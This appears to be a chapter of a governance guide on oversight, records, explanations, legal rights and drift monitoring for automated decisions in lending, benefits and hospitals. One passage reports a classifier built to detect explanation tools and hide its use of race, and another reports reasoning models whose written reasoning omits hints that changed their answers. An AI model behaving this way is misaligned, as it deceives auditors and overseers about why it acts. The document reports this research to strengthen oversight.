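| Human-in-the-loop | The system acts only if a person approves | No action follows |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system acts unless a person objects | The action goes ahead |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system acts without anyone's involvement | The action goes ahead |

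The admissions officers were in control, while MiDAS often worked with nobody in the loop. The levels describe who has authority but don't measure how well they use it. A clerk in the loop who approves everything offers no more protection than one on the loop who never objects. IOSCO warns, in passages quoted on Mondaq, that overseers may rely too much on AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. It wants firms to consider whether overseers know the system's design and limitations, and whether there is enough accountability for their oversight.

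Other officials doubt that people can review AI agents one action at a time. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. On 30 June, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, said in *Agents of change* that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

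Breeden is right that a person could not keep up with every step of a busy agent, but her point about agents is no reason for a bank to stop reviewing a few dozen refused mortgages.

In June 2026, the FSB opened a consultation on 12 proposed sound practices for financial institutions, with comments due by 22 July (FSB, 2026). One practice distinguishes six models of oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. For agents, the FSB favours "human-in-command", in which people limit what an agent may do on its own rather than approve individual decisions. It expects that as the number of agents grows, banks will need other AI systems to alert a person when an agent's behaviour drifts or its performance becomes unacceptable.

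In a response to the consultation, Shankar S objects that the proposal does not address whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees. In one of the FSB's examples, a person intervenes when the AI's outputs have low confidence, so errors that an agent reports with high confidence would never reach a person. A monitor built on a similar model may miss these errors too, since language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Banks could test for this by planting errors in an agent's work, including some reported with high confidence, and counting how many the monitor flags for a person.

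## Keeping decisions open to explanation and challenge

Reviewers miss errors, and the person affected by a decision is often the first to notice them. A loan applicant may know that she made a payment the bank counted as missed. She can use that knowledge only if the bank tells her what it relied on and considers her objection. To answer her properly, the bank needs a record of how it reached the decision.

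### What to record

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that organisations should keep records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to the effects of its decisions. They take the idea from English administrative law, which treats decision-making as a process that begins before the decision itself. Many problems start outside the model, for instance in the purpose an organisation uses it for, and an incomplete record can lead an investigator to look in the wrong place.

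Suppose a bank estimates the probability that an applicant will default with this formula:

log-odds of default = −5 + 4*d* + 0.6*m* − 0.1*j*

Here *d* is the share of monthly income that goes on debt repayments, *m* is the number of missed payments in the past two years, and *j* is the number of years in the current job. The bank refuses anyone with a probability of 5% or more. Marta earns €2,000 a month, repays €800, has two missed payments on file and has been in her job for three years. Her log-odds are −2.5, which is a probability of 7.6%, so the bank refuses her.

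| Entry | Marta's record | An error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Income €2,000, repayments €800, two missed payments, three years in job | Somebody mistyped her income |
| Data source | Income from her form, missed payments from a credit agency | The agency mixed her up with another person |
| Model version | 4.2 | The bank had already withdrawn this version |
| Settings | An empty job field counts as zero years | The software replaced a missing fact with an assumption |
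| Score | 7.6% | Staff saw a different figure from the one the model produced |
| Cut-off | 5% | This cut-off belongs to another type of loan |
| Known error rate | Of 2,000 past borrowers scored at 7–8%, 80 defaulted | The model overestimates risk in this range |
| Reviewer's action and reasons | Confirmed after 40 seconds, "score above limit" | The reviewer checked nothing except the score |

Only some of these errors would change the result. If Marta really earned €2,500, the model would give 5.6% and the bank would still refuse her. If one of the missed payments belonged to somebody else, the model would give 4.3% and she would get the loan.

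The entry for the known error rate shows a fault that correcting Marta's data would not reveal. Only 4% of past borrowers with scores like hers defaulted, which is below the bank's 5% cut-off. The bank has this figure only because it accepted riskier applicants until last year. A lender that has always refused applicants with a predicted default risk above 5% cannot learn from its own loans how many of them would have repaid.

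For a language model, the settings include the prompt, the temperature and any documents the software retrieved. Organisations often fail to record these because nobody thinks they will matter, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. They also warn against recording and disclosing everything, since the relevant entry can be hard to find in a huge log and the log may threaten people's privacy.

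### Replaying a decision

With a complete record, the bank can run Marta's data through version 4.2 again. If the result is 7.6%, the record probably contains everything that affected the score, and nobody changed the figure afterwards. But the second run uses the same list of missed payments as the original, so it would return 7.6% even if one of them belonged to someone else. Robodebt's averaging rule likewise produced the same false debt every time.

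A replay is more informative when the bank changes the data or the model. Rerunning the decision with the disputed payment corrected shows whether that error caused the refusal. Running the same data through other equally accurate models shows whether the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model.

A language model may give a different answer when someone replays a decision, so the organisation must also store the original output. Replaying the decision many times can still show how much chance affected it. If 30 out of 100 runs approve an application that the system refused, chance played a large part in the refusal, and a person should decide the case afresh. Even if all 100 runs refuse it, the refusal may be wrong, because the model may be making the same mistake each time.

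### Three types of explanation

A bank can explain a refusal by naming the factors that contributed most. Suppose the average applicant spends 25% of income on debt, has 0.5 missed payments and has been in the same job for five years. Compared with this person, Marta's missed payments add 0.9 to her log-odds, her debts add 0.6 and her shorter time in the job adds 0.2. The bank would therefore name the missed payments first.

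If the bank instead compares her with someone with no debts, no missed payments and a new job, her debts add 1.6 and her missed payments 1.2, while her three years in the job subtract 0.3. Her debts are now the largest factor, and her time in the job counts in her favour. Both explanations of the model are correct, so a list of factors means little unless the bank states what it compared her with.

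A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the result. The bank would have accepted Marta if she had repaid €575 a month instead of €800, or if she had been in her job about four and a half years longer. Which of these changes is smaller is a matter of judgement. The bank may also replace the model before she has made either change, and the advice could then be out of date.

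*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws on earlier work that distinguishes advice about what to change from an appeal. Such advice assumes that the decision was correct, while an appeal allows for wrong or incomplete data. Marta might spend a year paying off debts when she only needed the credit agency to delete someone else's missed payment from her record.

The bank can also explain its procedure, including where the data came from, what the model contributed and what the reviewer did. Marta would learn that the record of her missed payments came from a credit agency and that the reviewer spent 40 seconds on her file. This may be more useful in a challenge than knowing how the model weighed her debts, which the explanation would not cover. It is also the easiest explanation to give truthfully, since nobody has to interpret the model.

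### Can people trust the explanations?

Once the bank has chosen a comparison, it can calculate exactly how much each of the three terms in Marta's formula contributes to the result. For a complex model, developers often use another program that varies the inputs slightly, measures how the output changes and estimates which factors matter. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods.

Slack and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can deceive these explanation methods. They built a classifier that judged real people by race alone but switched to a harmless feature when it detected the artificial inputs that the explanation program generates. LIME's explanations then mostly named the harmless feature. SHAP was harder to fool but not immune. The experiment does not show how often developers attempt this.

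Explanations can also fail when everybody is honest. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined its classification. They replaced a network's trained numbers with random ones, which destroyed what it had learned, yet some methods, though not all, highlighted almost the same parts as before. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often differ on which features matter most, and that practitioners tend to resolve these differences with improvised rules of thumb. An organisation could therefore choose the method whose explanations it finds most convenient, even without meaning to.

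Language models can explain their reasoning fluently, but the explanation may leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but a bank should not send applicants a model's written reasoning as the reason for a refusal unless it has run a similar test.

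Counterfactual explanations are easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed data and see whether the result changes. The check covers only that version of the model. Under another equally accurate version, Marta might need to reduce her repayments to €500, or she might be accepted without changing anything.

### Opacity by choice

Applicants are left uninformed only partly because complex models are hard to interpret. A bank that cannot fully explain a neural network can still disclose the model's training data, aims, cut-off and error rates. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) call withholding such information deliberate opacity, and argue that organisations often use technical opacity as cover for it.

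A principal–agent problem arises when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different interests and better information. A car owner, for example, may be unable to tell whether a mechanic's repair was necessary. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisations that make important decisions as its agents. They count private lenders and employers among these agents because discrimination and consumer protection laws give such firms duties to the public.

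Such an agent may put too little effort into a system because outsiders cannot see how much better it could be. It may also concentrate on the errors people will blame it for. If Marta's bank lends to someone who defaults, the loss appears in its accounts, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody finds out. Disclosure would reveal these priorities, so the organisation has a reason to resist it even when everyone else would benefit.

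Cofone and Strandburg say that automation does not remove the problem, because people still make choices when they design or buy the system. They cite Amazon, which trained a program on its past hiring decisions and found that it put women at a disadvantage. Organisations also choose some of the technical opacity, since they decide whether to use a readable model. Cofone and Strandburg say that using one often reduces performance only slightly. In the kidney study, for example, a readable decision tree was almost as accurate as the best model. It is debatable whether the small gain in accuracy justifies using a less readable model, but someone has to make that choice and can be asked to defend it.

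One proposal is for organisations to start by disclosing information that reveals little, mainly error rates and how errors fall on different groups. If one group suffers far more errors than another, or one type of error is much more common than the other, a legal presumption in favour of further disclosure would apply. The organisation could rebut it by justifying the pattern.

Unequal error rates are weak evidence of bad faith. A benefits office that considers a false accusation nine times as bad as a missed fraud should miss many more frauds than it makes false accusations. If it has published that ratio, it can easily rebut the presumption. A lender may have more trouble doing so, because it does not know how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

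### When secrecy is justified

Organisations usually defend secrecy by arguing that people would otherwise "game" the system by making themselves look more deserving than they are. This does happen. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who coordinated in online forums to exploit the company's algorithm, which Uber kept updating to close the loopholes. A tax office that published exactly which returns it audits would help people evade tax.

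Disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if all four of the following conditions hold, according to Cofone and Strandburg:

- The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the organisation really wants to know.
- People can change the characteristics that the organisation discloses.
- Changing them costs less than the better result is worth.
- The change improves the result without making the person any more deserving of it.

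Few of the facts in Marta's case meet all four conditions. She cannot undo a missed payment, and if she pays off debts she really becomes a safer borrower. She could lie about how long she has been in her job, but the bank can ask for her contract. By contrast, if a benefits office revealed that it checks only claims above €500, dishonest people could claim €490. That office has good reason to keep the limit secret from claimants, though not from an auditor.

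Trade secrets can also justify some secrecy. A company that spends years developing a credit model may be unable to recover its costs if competitors can copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept this justification for models sold on the open market, but not for models that a public body develops itself or orders to its own specification, since the public has already paid for the work.

They add that trade secrets normally last only until a competitor works out how a product was made or invents it independently. Competitors can rarely do either with a decision system, because its results are scattered among thousands of individuals and often only the organisation using it has the data. The law may therefore protect these secrets longer than needed to reward the developer. Disclosing different information to different audiences can reduce the conflict. The applicant could see her own data and the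 main reasons, an auditor could inspect the model, and competitors would see neither.

### Rights under EU data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

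Companies could once try to avoid Article 22 by having a credit agency only produce a score and a bank only use it. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but called the details a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the probability score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the decision, because the agency would deny having made one and the lender would not have the information.

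The Court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". In the German case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. A university whose admissions staff use a score as a rough guide is in a different position. An organisation that claims its staff decide independently should be able to prove it. One way to test the claim is to plant errors in the scores and check whether staff notice them.

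In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

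If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. A national law cannot bar access to trade secrets as a general rule. The company therefore does not decide for itself whether secrecy is justified, but applicants still depend on the authority or court having the time and expertise to examine the material.

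The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU rules. The proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that this would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. Member states' governments then appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22 from their own draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

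The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, and the two sides will then negotiate. Until they agree, the current Article 22 remains in force. The governments' text could also affect applicants who request their personal data. An organisation could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Its example is a person who sends many near-identical requests purely to cause harm, so an ordinary request like Marta's should not count as excessive.

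### What the AI Act adds

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with records and explanations for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions must tell the deployer about accuracy, known risks, how to interpret the output and how to use the logs |
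| 86 | Deployer | On request, it must explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

Article 12 requires less detail than the record of Marta's loan. Logs must help people to detect risks and monitor the system, but the article does not generally require entries such as the score, cut-off and reviewer's reasons. It does set minimum contents for logs of remote biometric identification, including the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. Such a log would have helped the Fargo detectives in the Lipps case.

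Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a person made the final decision with help from an AI system. But it does not give people a right to have the decision changed, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

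Articles 12 and 13 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter but depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

### A secret score in a criminal court

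American courts have allowed more secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. The sentencing judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis as high-risk. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighed different factors, and Loomis argued that he therefore could not test the program's accuracy.

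The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the program and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It ruled that courts may consider such scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and not as the deciding factor. Reports that include the scores must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data and that some studies suggest they may overestimate the risk of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

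Checking the inputs would reveal somebody else's conviction on the file, just as it would reveal Marta's stray missed payment, but it would not show whether the program gives too much weight to a correct fact. The required warnings do not solve this either, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable, but not how often it is wrong, cannot tell how much to discount it.

### A duty to explain without the evidence

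The organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the information it needs. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Jankov and Piernot pointed out that the company using a system, its software supplier and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of the evidence. Company logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds. If the provider has since replaced the model, it may be impossible to establish which configuration produced the disputed result.

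The AI Act only partly closes this gap. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the decision, but much of the technical knowledge remains with the provider. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If Marta discovers nine months after the refusal that a payment was wrongly recorded as missed, a bank that followed only this minimum might have no logs left to check. But keeping detailed personal data forever would create privacy risks, so a reasonable period would run until the deadline for complaints and legal claims has passed.

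A deployer can best obtain the evidence by asking for it before it signs a contract. The bank could require its provider to:

- return the model version and settings with every score;
- give notice before it changes or retires a version, and keep old versions available for replay;
- supply current error rates for the type of applicant the bank serves;
- give a court or regulator access to the model, under confidentiality if necessary.

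A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large provider. It can still store its own inputs, outputs, cut-offs and reviewers' reasons, and decline to use a system for decisions it could not explain.

### Presuming that the computer was right

Missing records are most harmful when the law requires the accused to show that the computer was wrong. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors used to have to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use its records, but Parliament repealed that rule in 1999. The Law Commission had recommended the repeal, partly because it believed most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes.

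The Horizon convictions showed how wrong that presumption could be. Without it, trials would become slow and expensive, because prosecutors would have to prove the reliability of every phone bill and till receipt. But a defendant normally needs the operator's fault reports to raise a doubt, and the operator may be the accuser. Between January and April 2025, when the presumption was still in force, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it in criminal cases. The law may have changed since, so anyone facing computer evidence may want to check it.

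The presumption that a computer was working properly is especially unsuited to probabilistic systems. A face-recognition program that returns the wrong person may still be working as its developers intended, with its usual error rate. Proof that it was working properly would therefore not show whether a particular match was correct. A court would learn more from the error rate for similar images and from evidence that did not come from the program.

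### Making a challenge possible

A legal right to contest a decision helps only people who know about the decision and how to object. Lyons and colleagues cite reports of American states that used algorithms without telling people that a decision had been made, explaining it adequately or saying how to appeal. They also cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social-media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of those users found no instructions for appealing or never received a reply.

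Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation and found agreement that the right to contest an algorithmic decision exists to protect individuals, and that it needs the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. They found less agreement on what the right means in detail. The GDPR does not settle this, because it lets organisations decide how to review a contested decision.

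In Marta's case, the refusal letter should state the two missed payments, name the credit agency and explain how to object. If she objects, someone who did not handle the original application should look at evidence from outside the bank's file, such as a statement from the lender she supposedly failed to pay. Marta should have to identify the disputed fact but not prove that the model is wrong, because she has no access to the model. If she is right, the bank should reconsider the application, and the agency should correct its file and inform other lenders that received the false entry. If a decision cuts off somebody's income, the organisation should also consider suspending it until the review is over.

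A system can make many errors and still draw few complaints. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them because of a factual mistake. If 50 of those 1,000 appeal and the bank corrects 40 of their cases, it will record successful appeals for 0.4% of refusals, although 10% were mistaken. To estimate how many mistakes remain uncorrected, the bank would have to check a random sample of refusals itself.

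## Monitoring a system in use and stopping it

A bank that checks a random sample of its refusals learns how often its system was wrong that month. A year later the same system may do worse, even if nobody has altered it, because the applicants or the data have changed, which engineers call *drift*. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for doctors, nobody systematically re-evaluates most of the AI tools that clinics and hospitals use.

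### Why a tested system gets worse

One reason is that the people a system assesses change. If a factory closes, a benefits office will receive claims from people with thirty years of steady work, and its fraud model's training data may include few people like them.

The same data may also change in meaning. For example, a payslip dated during a period of unemployment may be good evidence of fraud until a new law lets claimants work ten hours a week. The model still receives the same data, but the payslip is no longer suspicious. *From Algorithm to Bedside* attributes such shifts in hospitals to changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment and earlier treatment, and notes that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably once it began.

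People also adapt to the system. Claimants may learn the limit above which the office checks claims and keep theirs below it. Staff tired of false alarms may dismiss flags without reading them, so the office catches less fraud even though the model works as before.

Finally, the provider may update the model. When a company rents a language model and the provider replaces it, instructions written for the old version may no longer work. Unlike other kinds of drift, an update happens on an exact date, so the company can prepare for it if the provider gives notice.

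### What to watch while outcomes are missing

An organisation needs to know the right answers to calculate a system's error rate, but these often arrive late or not at all. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. In the meantime, an organisation can monitor other signs.

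| What to watch | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as age and income | Different people are applying, or a data feed has broken | The same inputs now mean something else |
| Scores | More or fewer people fall above the cut-off | The scores look normal but are wrong |
| Staff overrides | The system has changed, or the staff's attention has | Errors that reviewers do not notice |
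| Appeals | More people have found an error | People who do not appeal |
| Randomly audited cases | The error rate has changed | Errors confined to a small group |

Only the audits measure the error rate directly. The other signs are cheaper and may give an earlier warning.

Financial firms often track inputs and scores with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each band now (*a*ᵢ) with the share in an earlier period (*e*ᵢ):

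PSI = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ)

Suppose 70% of claims used to get a low score, 20% a medium one and 10% a high one, and the shares are now 55%, 25% and 20%. The population stability index (PSI) is about 0.12, below the usual alarm level of 0.2, so the office would get no alert even though the share of high-scoring claims has doubled. An office that stops payments on high scores should monitor that share directly.

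With few cases, PSI has the opposite fault and raises false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with batches drawn from an unchanged dataset, so every alarm was false. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100, and on one or two days with 200. If 50 cases fall into ten bands, each band should hold about five but can easily hold two or eight by chance.

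Another detector in the trial, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days and detected a large artificial shift in people's ages on up to 90% of days. A third, MMD, rarely raised false alarms but missed almost every real shift. Singh says stricter thresholds greatly reduce false alarms, but his detailed tables list the same number of false alarms with and without stricter thresholds for all three tests he tried them on. He also used only one dataset. An organisation should therefore repeat the trial on its own unchanged data before it picks a detector.

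Some methods try to detect errors without knowing the outcomes. One popular open-source tool uses the model's confidence, so if that averages 92% on new cases, the tool estimates that 8% of the predictions are wrong. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that checks for disagreement between plausible versions of a model and is designed to ignore harmless changes. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, and its detection rate varied between runs. Neither method would detect errors caused by the new law on working while unemployed if the payslips, scores and confidence all stayed the same, so somebody has to check real cases.

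A lender can learn about the people it would normally refuse by accepting a few at random. If 1,000 applicants a month score just above the cut-off and the lender accepts one in 20, it makes 600 such loans a year. If 7% of them default, its estimate of the default rate will be accurate to within about two percentage points. About 42 borrowers would default, which would hurt them as well as the lender, so the lender should do this only near the cut-off.

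### Setting a control limit

The error rate in an audit goes up and down by chance. A control limit marks the point at which chance is no longer a good explanation. Suppose the benefits office expects errors in 5% of decisions and audits 400 random cases a week. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. Engineers commonly set the limit three standard errors above the expected rate, which here is about 8.3%. The office expects 20 errors a week and acts if it finds 34 or more.

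If the system has not changed, this will happen in about 0.2% of weeks, or once in nine years. But an agency that keeps such a chart for each of 50 offices will get a false alarm roughly every ten weeks. A limit of two standard errors, or 29 errors, would give a single office one or two false alarms a year. That rate is acceptable if an alarm prompts a closer look, but not if it shuts down the system.

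If the error rate doubles to 10%, the rate found in the audit will exceed the 8.3% limit in about 86% of weeks, so the office will soon know. If the error rate rises only to 7%, the audit will find a rate above the limit in about 14% of weeks, and the first alarm will take seven weeks on average. By then, an office that makes 20,000 decisions a week would have made about 2,800 more wrong decisions than it expected.

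A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches such small increases sooner. Each week, the office takes the number of errors, subtracts 24 and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. The number 24 is halfway between the 20 errors the office expects and the 28 it would expect at an error rate of 7%. Suppose seven audits find 22, 24, 25, 27, 28, 28 and 29 errors. None reaches 34, but the running total goes 0, 0, 1, 4, 8, 12, 17. If the office has set its alarm at 15, it will act in the seventh week.

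The office has to keep the expected rate fixed at 5%. If it recalculated that rate every month from recent results, the limit would rise along with the errors.

### When a good model looks bad

Outcomes can mislead even when they arrive on time, because a prediction can help bring about what it predicts or prompt people to prevent it. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out that the more harm a model prevents, the less accurate it appears.

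Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of those 40 from deteriorating. An auditor sees that only 20% of flagged patients deteriorated, down from 40% before doctors used the model, and may recommend scrapping the model even though it works.

A hospital could avoid this by hiding the output for some patients at random, but once doctors rely on the model, that may put those patients at risk. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how much the model changed the rate of harm and correct for it:

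true share = observed share − (change in the rate of harm / share of patients flagged)

Here the model lowered the rate of harm among all patients by 2 percentage points and flagged 10% of them, so the true share is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%. The method worked well in simulations, but in a real hospital it depends on knowing how much the treatment helps, which is hard to establish without a trial. Results for patients who were not flagged are simpler to use, because they had no alert that could have changed their treatment.

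### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of sepsis patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

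Much of the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after doctors had acted. Epic replied that the definition it now uses did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review).

The Michigan result is therefore mainly evidence of inadequate testing rather than drift, and a hospital could have found the problem in the first months of use. The model may also have drifted. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news site STAT in which the model's predictive value fell significantly over time.

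Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, while the old version ran silently in the background. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. However, to catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one of 37, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off might miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with its own cut-off, a hospital received 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

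The original model stayed in use after the criticism. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations still used the original model and 95 used the new version.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version before showing its scores to any clinician. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, calculated its accuracy week by week and found no drift in just under six months. But the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that changed its definition partway through monitoring could easily mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift.

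### Planning changes in advance

When a supplier announces an update, a company can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases before it switches. Suppose it tests both on 1,000 past complaints, and they are both right or both wrong on 920. The new version corrects 30 of the old one's errors but makes 50 new ones. If the two were equally good, each would normally be right on 31 to 49 of the other 80 complaints. The new version was right on only 30, so the company has reason to keep the old one while it examines the 50 new errors.

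An organisation that runs its own model can respond to drift by retraining it, returning to an earlier version or alerting a person. Retraining at every alarm is risky because the new data may be faulty. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compared a rule that chooses among all three responses with a two-way rule. In 30 runs on one data stream, the two-way rule retrained the model 510 times before the simulated change began, while the three-way rule retrained it 60 times. Some of that retraining may have been justified, since the stream already contained some real drift.

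Regulators have a related problem with medical devices, because requiring a new approval for every update would slow repairs, while allowing any change would make the original approval mean little. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA issued its current guidance in August 2025.

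For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its scan-reading software every year on images from new machines, and to release the new version only if it still finds 95% of tumours in a fixed test set. Teaching the software to recognise a different disease would fall outside that plan. Article 43 of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the initial assessment do not require another assessment.

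A device with a change plan may still go unmonitored. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for monitoring after release. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example of such a plan, in which the hospital reviews the model every quarter and validates it again if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72.

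### Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor these systems and, if they have reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

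Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a likely link to its system. The latest dates, counted from when it learns of the incident, are:

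- 15 days in general;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A hasty repair could destroy evidence, so it is safer to switch the system off and keep an exact copy.

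Like Article 86, both articles will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. They also serve different purposes. If wrong benefit decisions rise from 5% to 7%, this may never produce an incident that anybody recognises as serious, and only the continuous monitoring under Article 72 would reveal the increase.

### A stopping plan

It is hard to decide to stop a system once an organisation depends on it, and any single bad week can pass for bad luck. The four health systems that tested Epic's new model could not run both versions silently, because their doctors relied on the alerts. An organisation should therefore decide beforehand when and how it will stop. The benefits office's plan might look like this:

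| Question | Answer in the plan |
|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | 34 errors in a weekly audit, a running total above 15, or any payment that the software stops without the required approval |
| Who can stop it? | The head of payments, or the duty manager at night, without asking anyone else |
| What happens instead? | The office pays all claims on time, and staff check the largest ones by hand |
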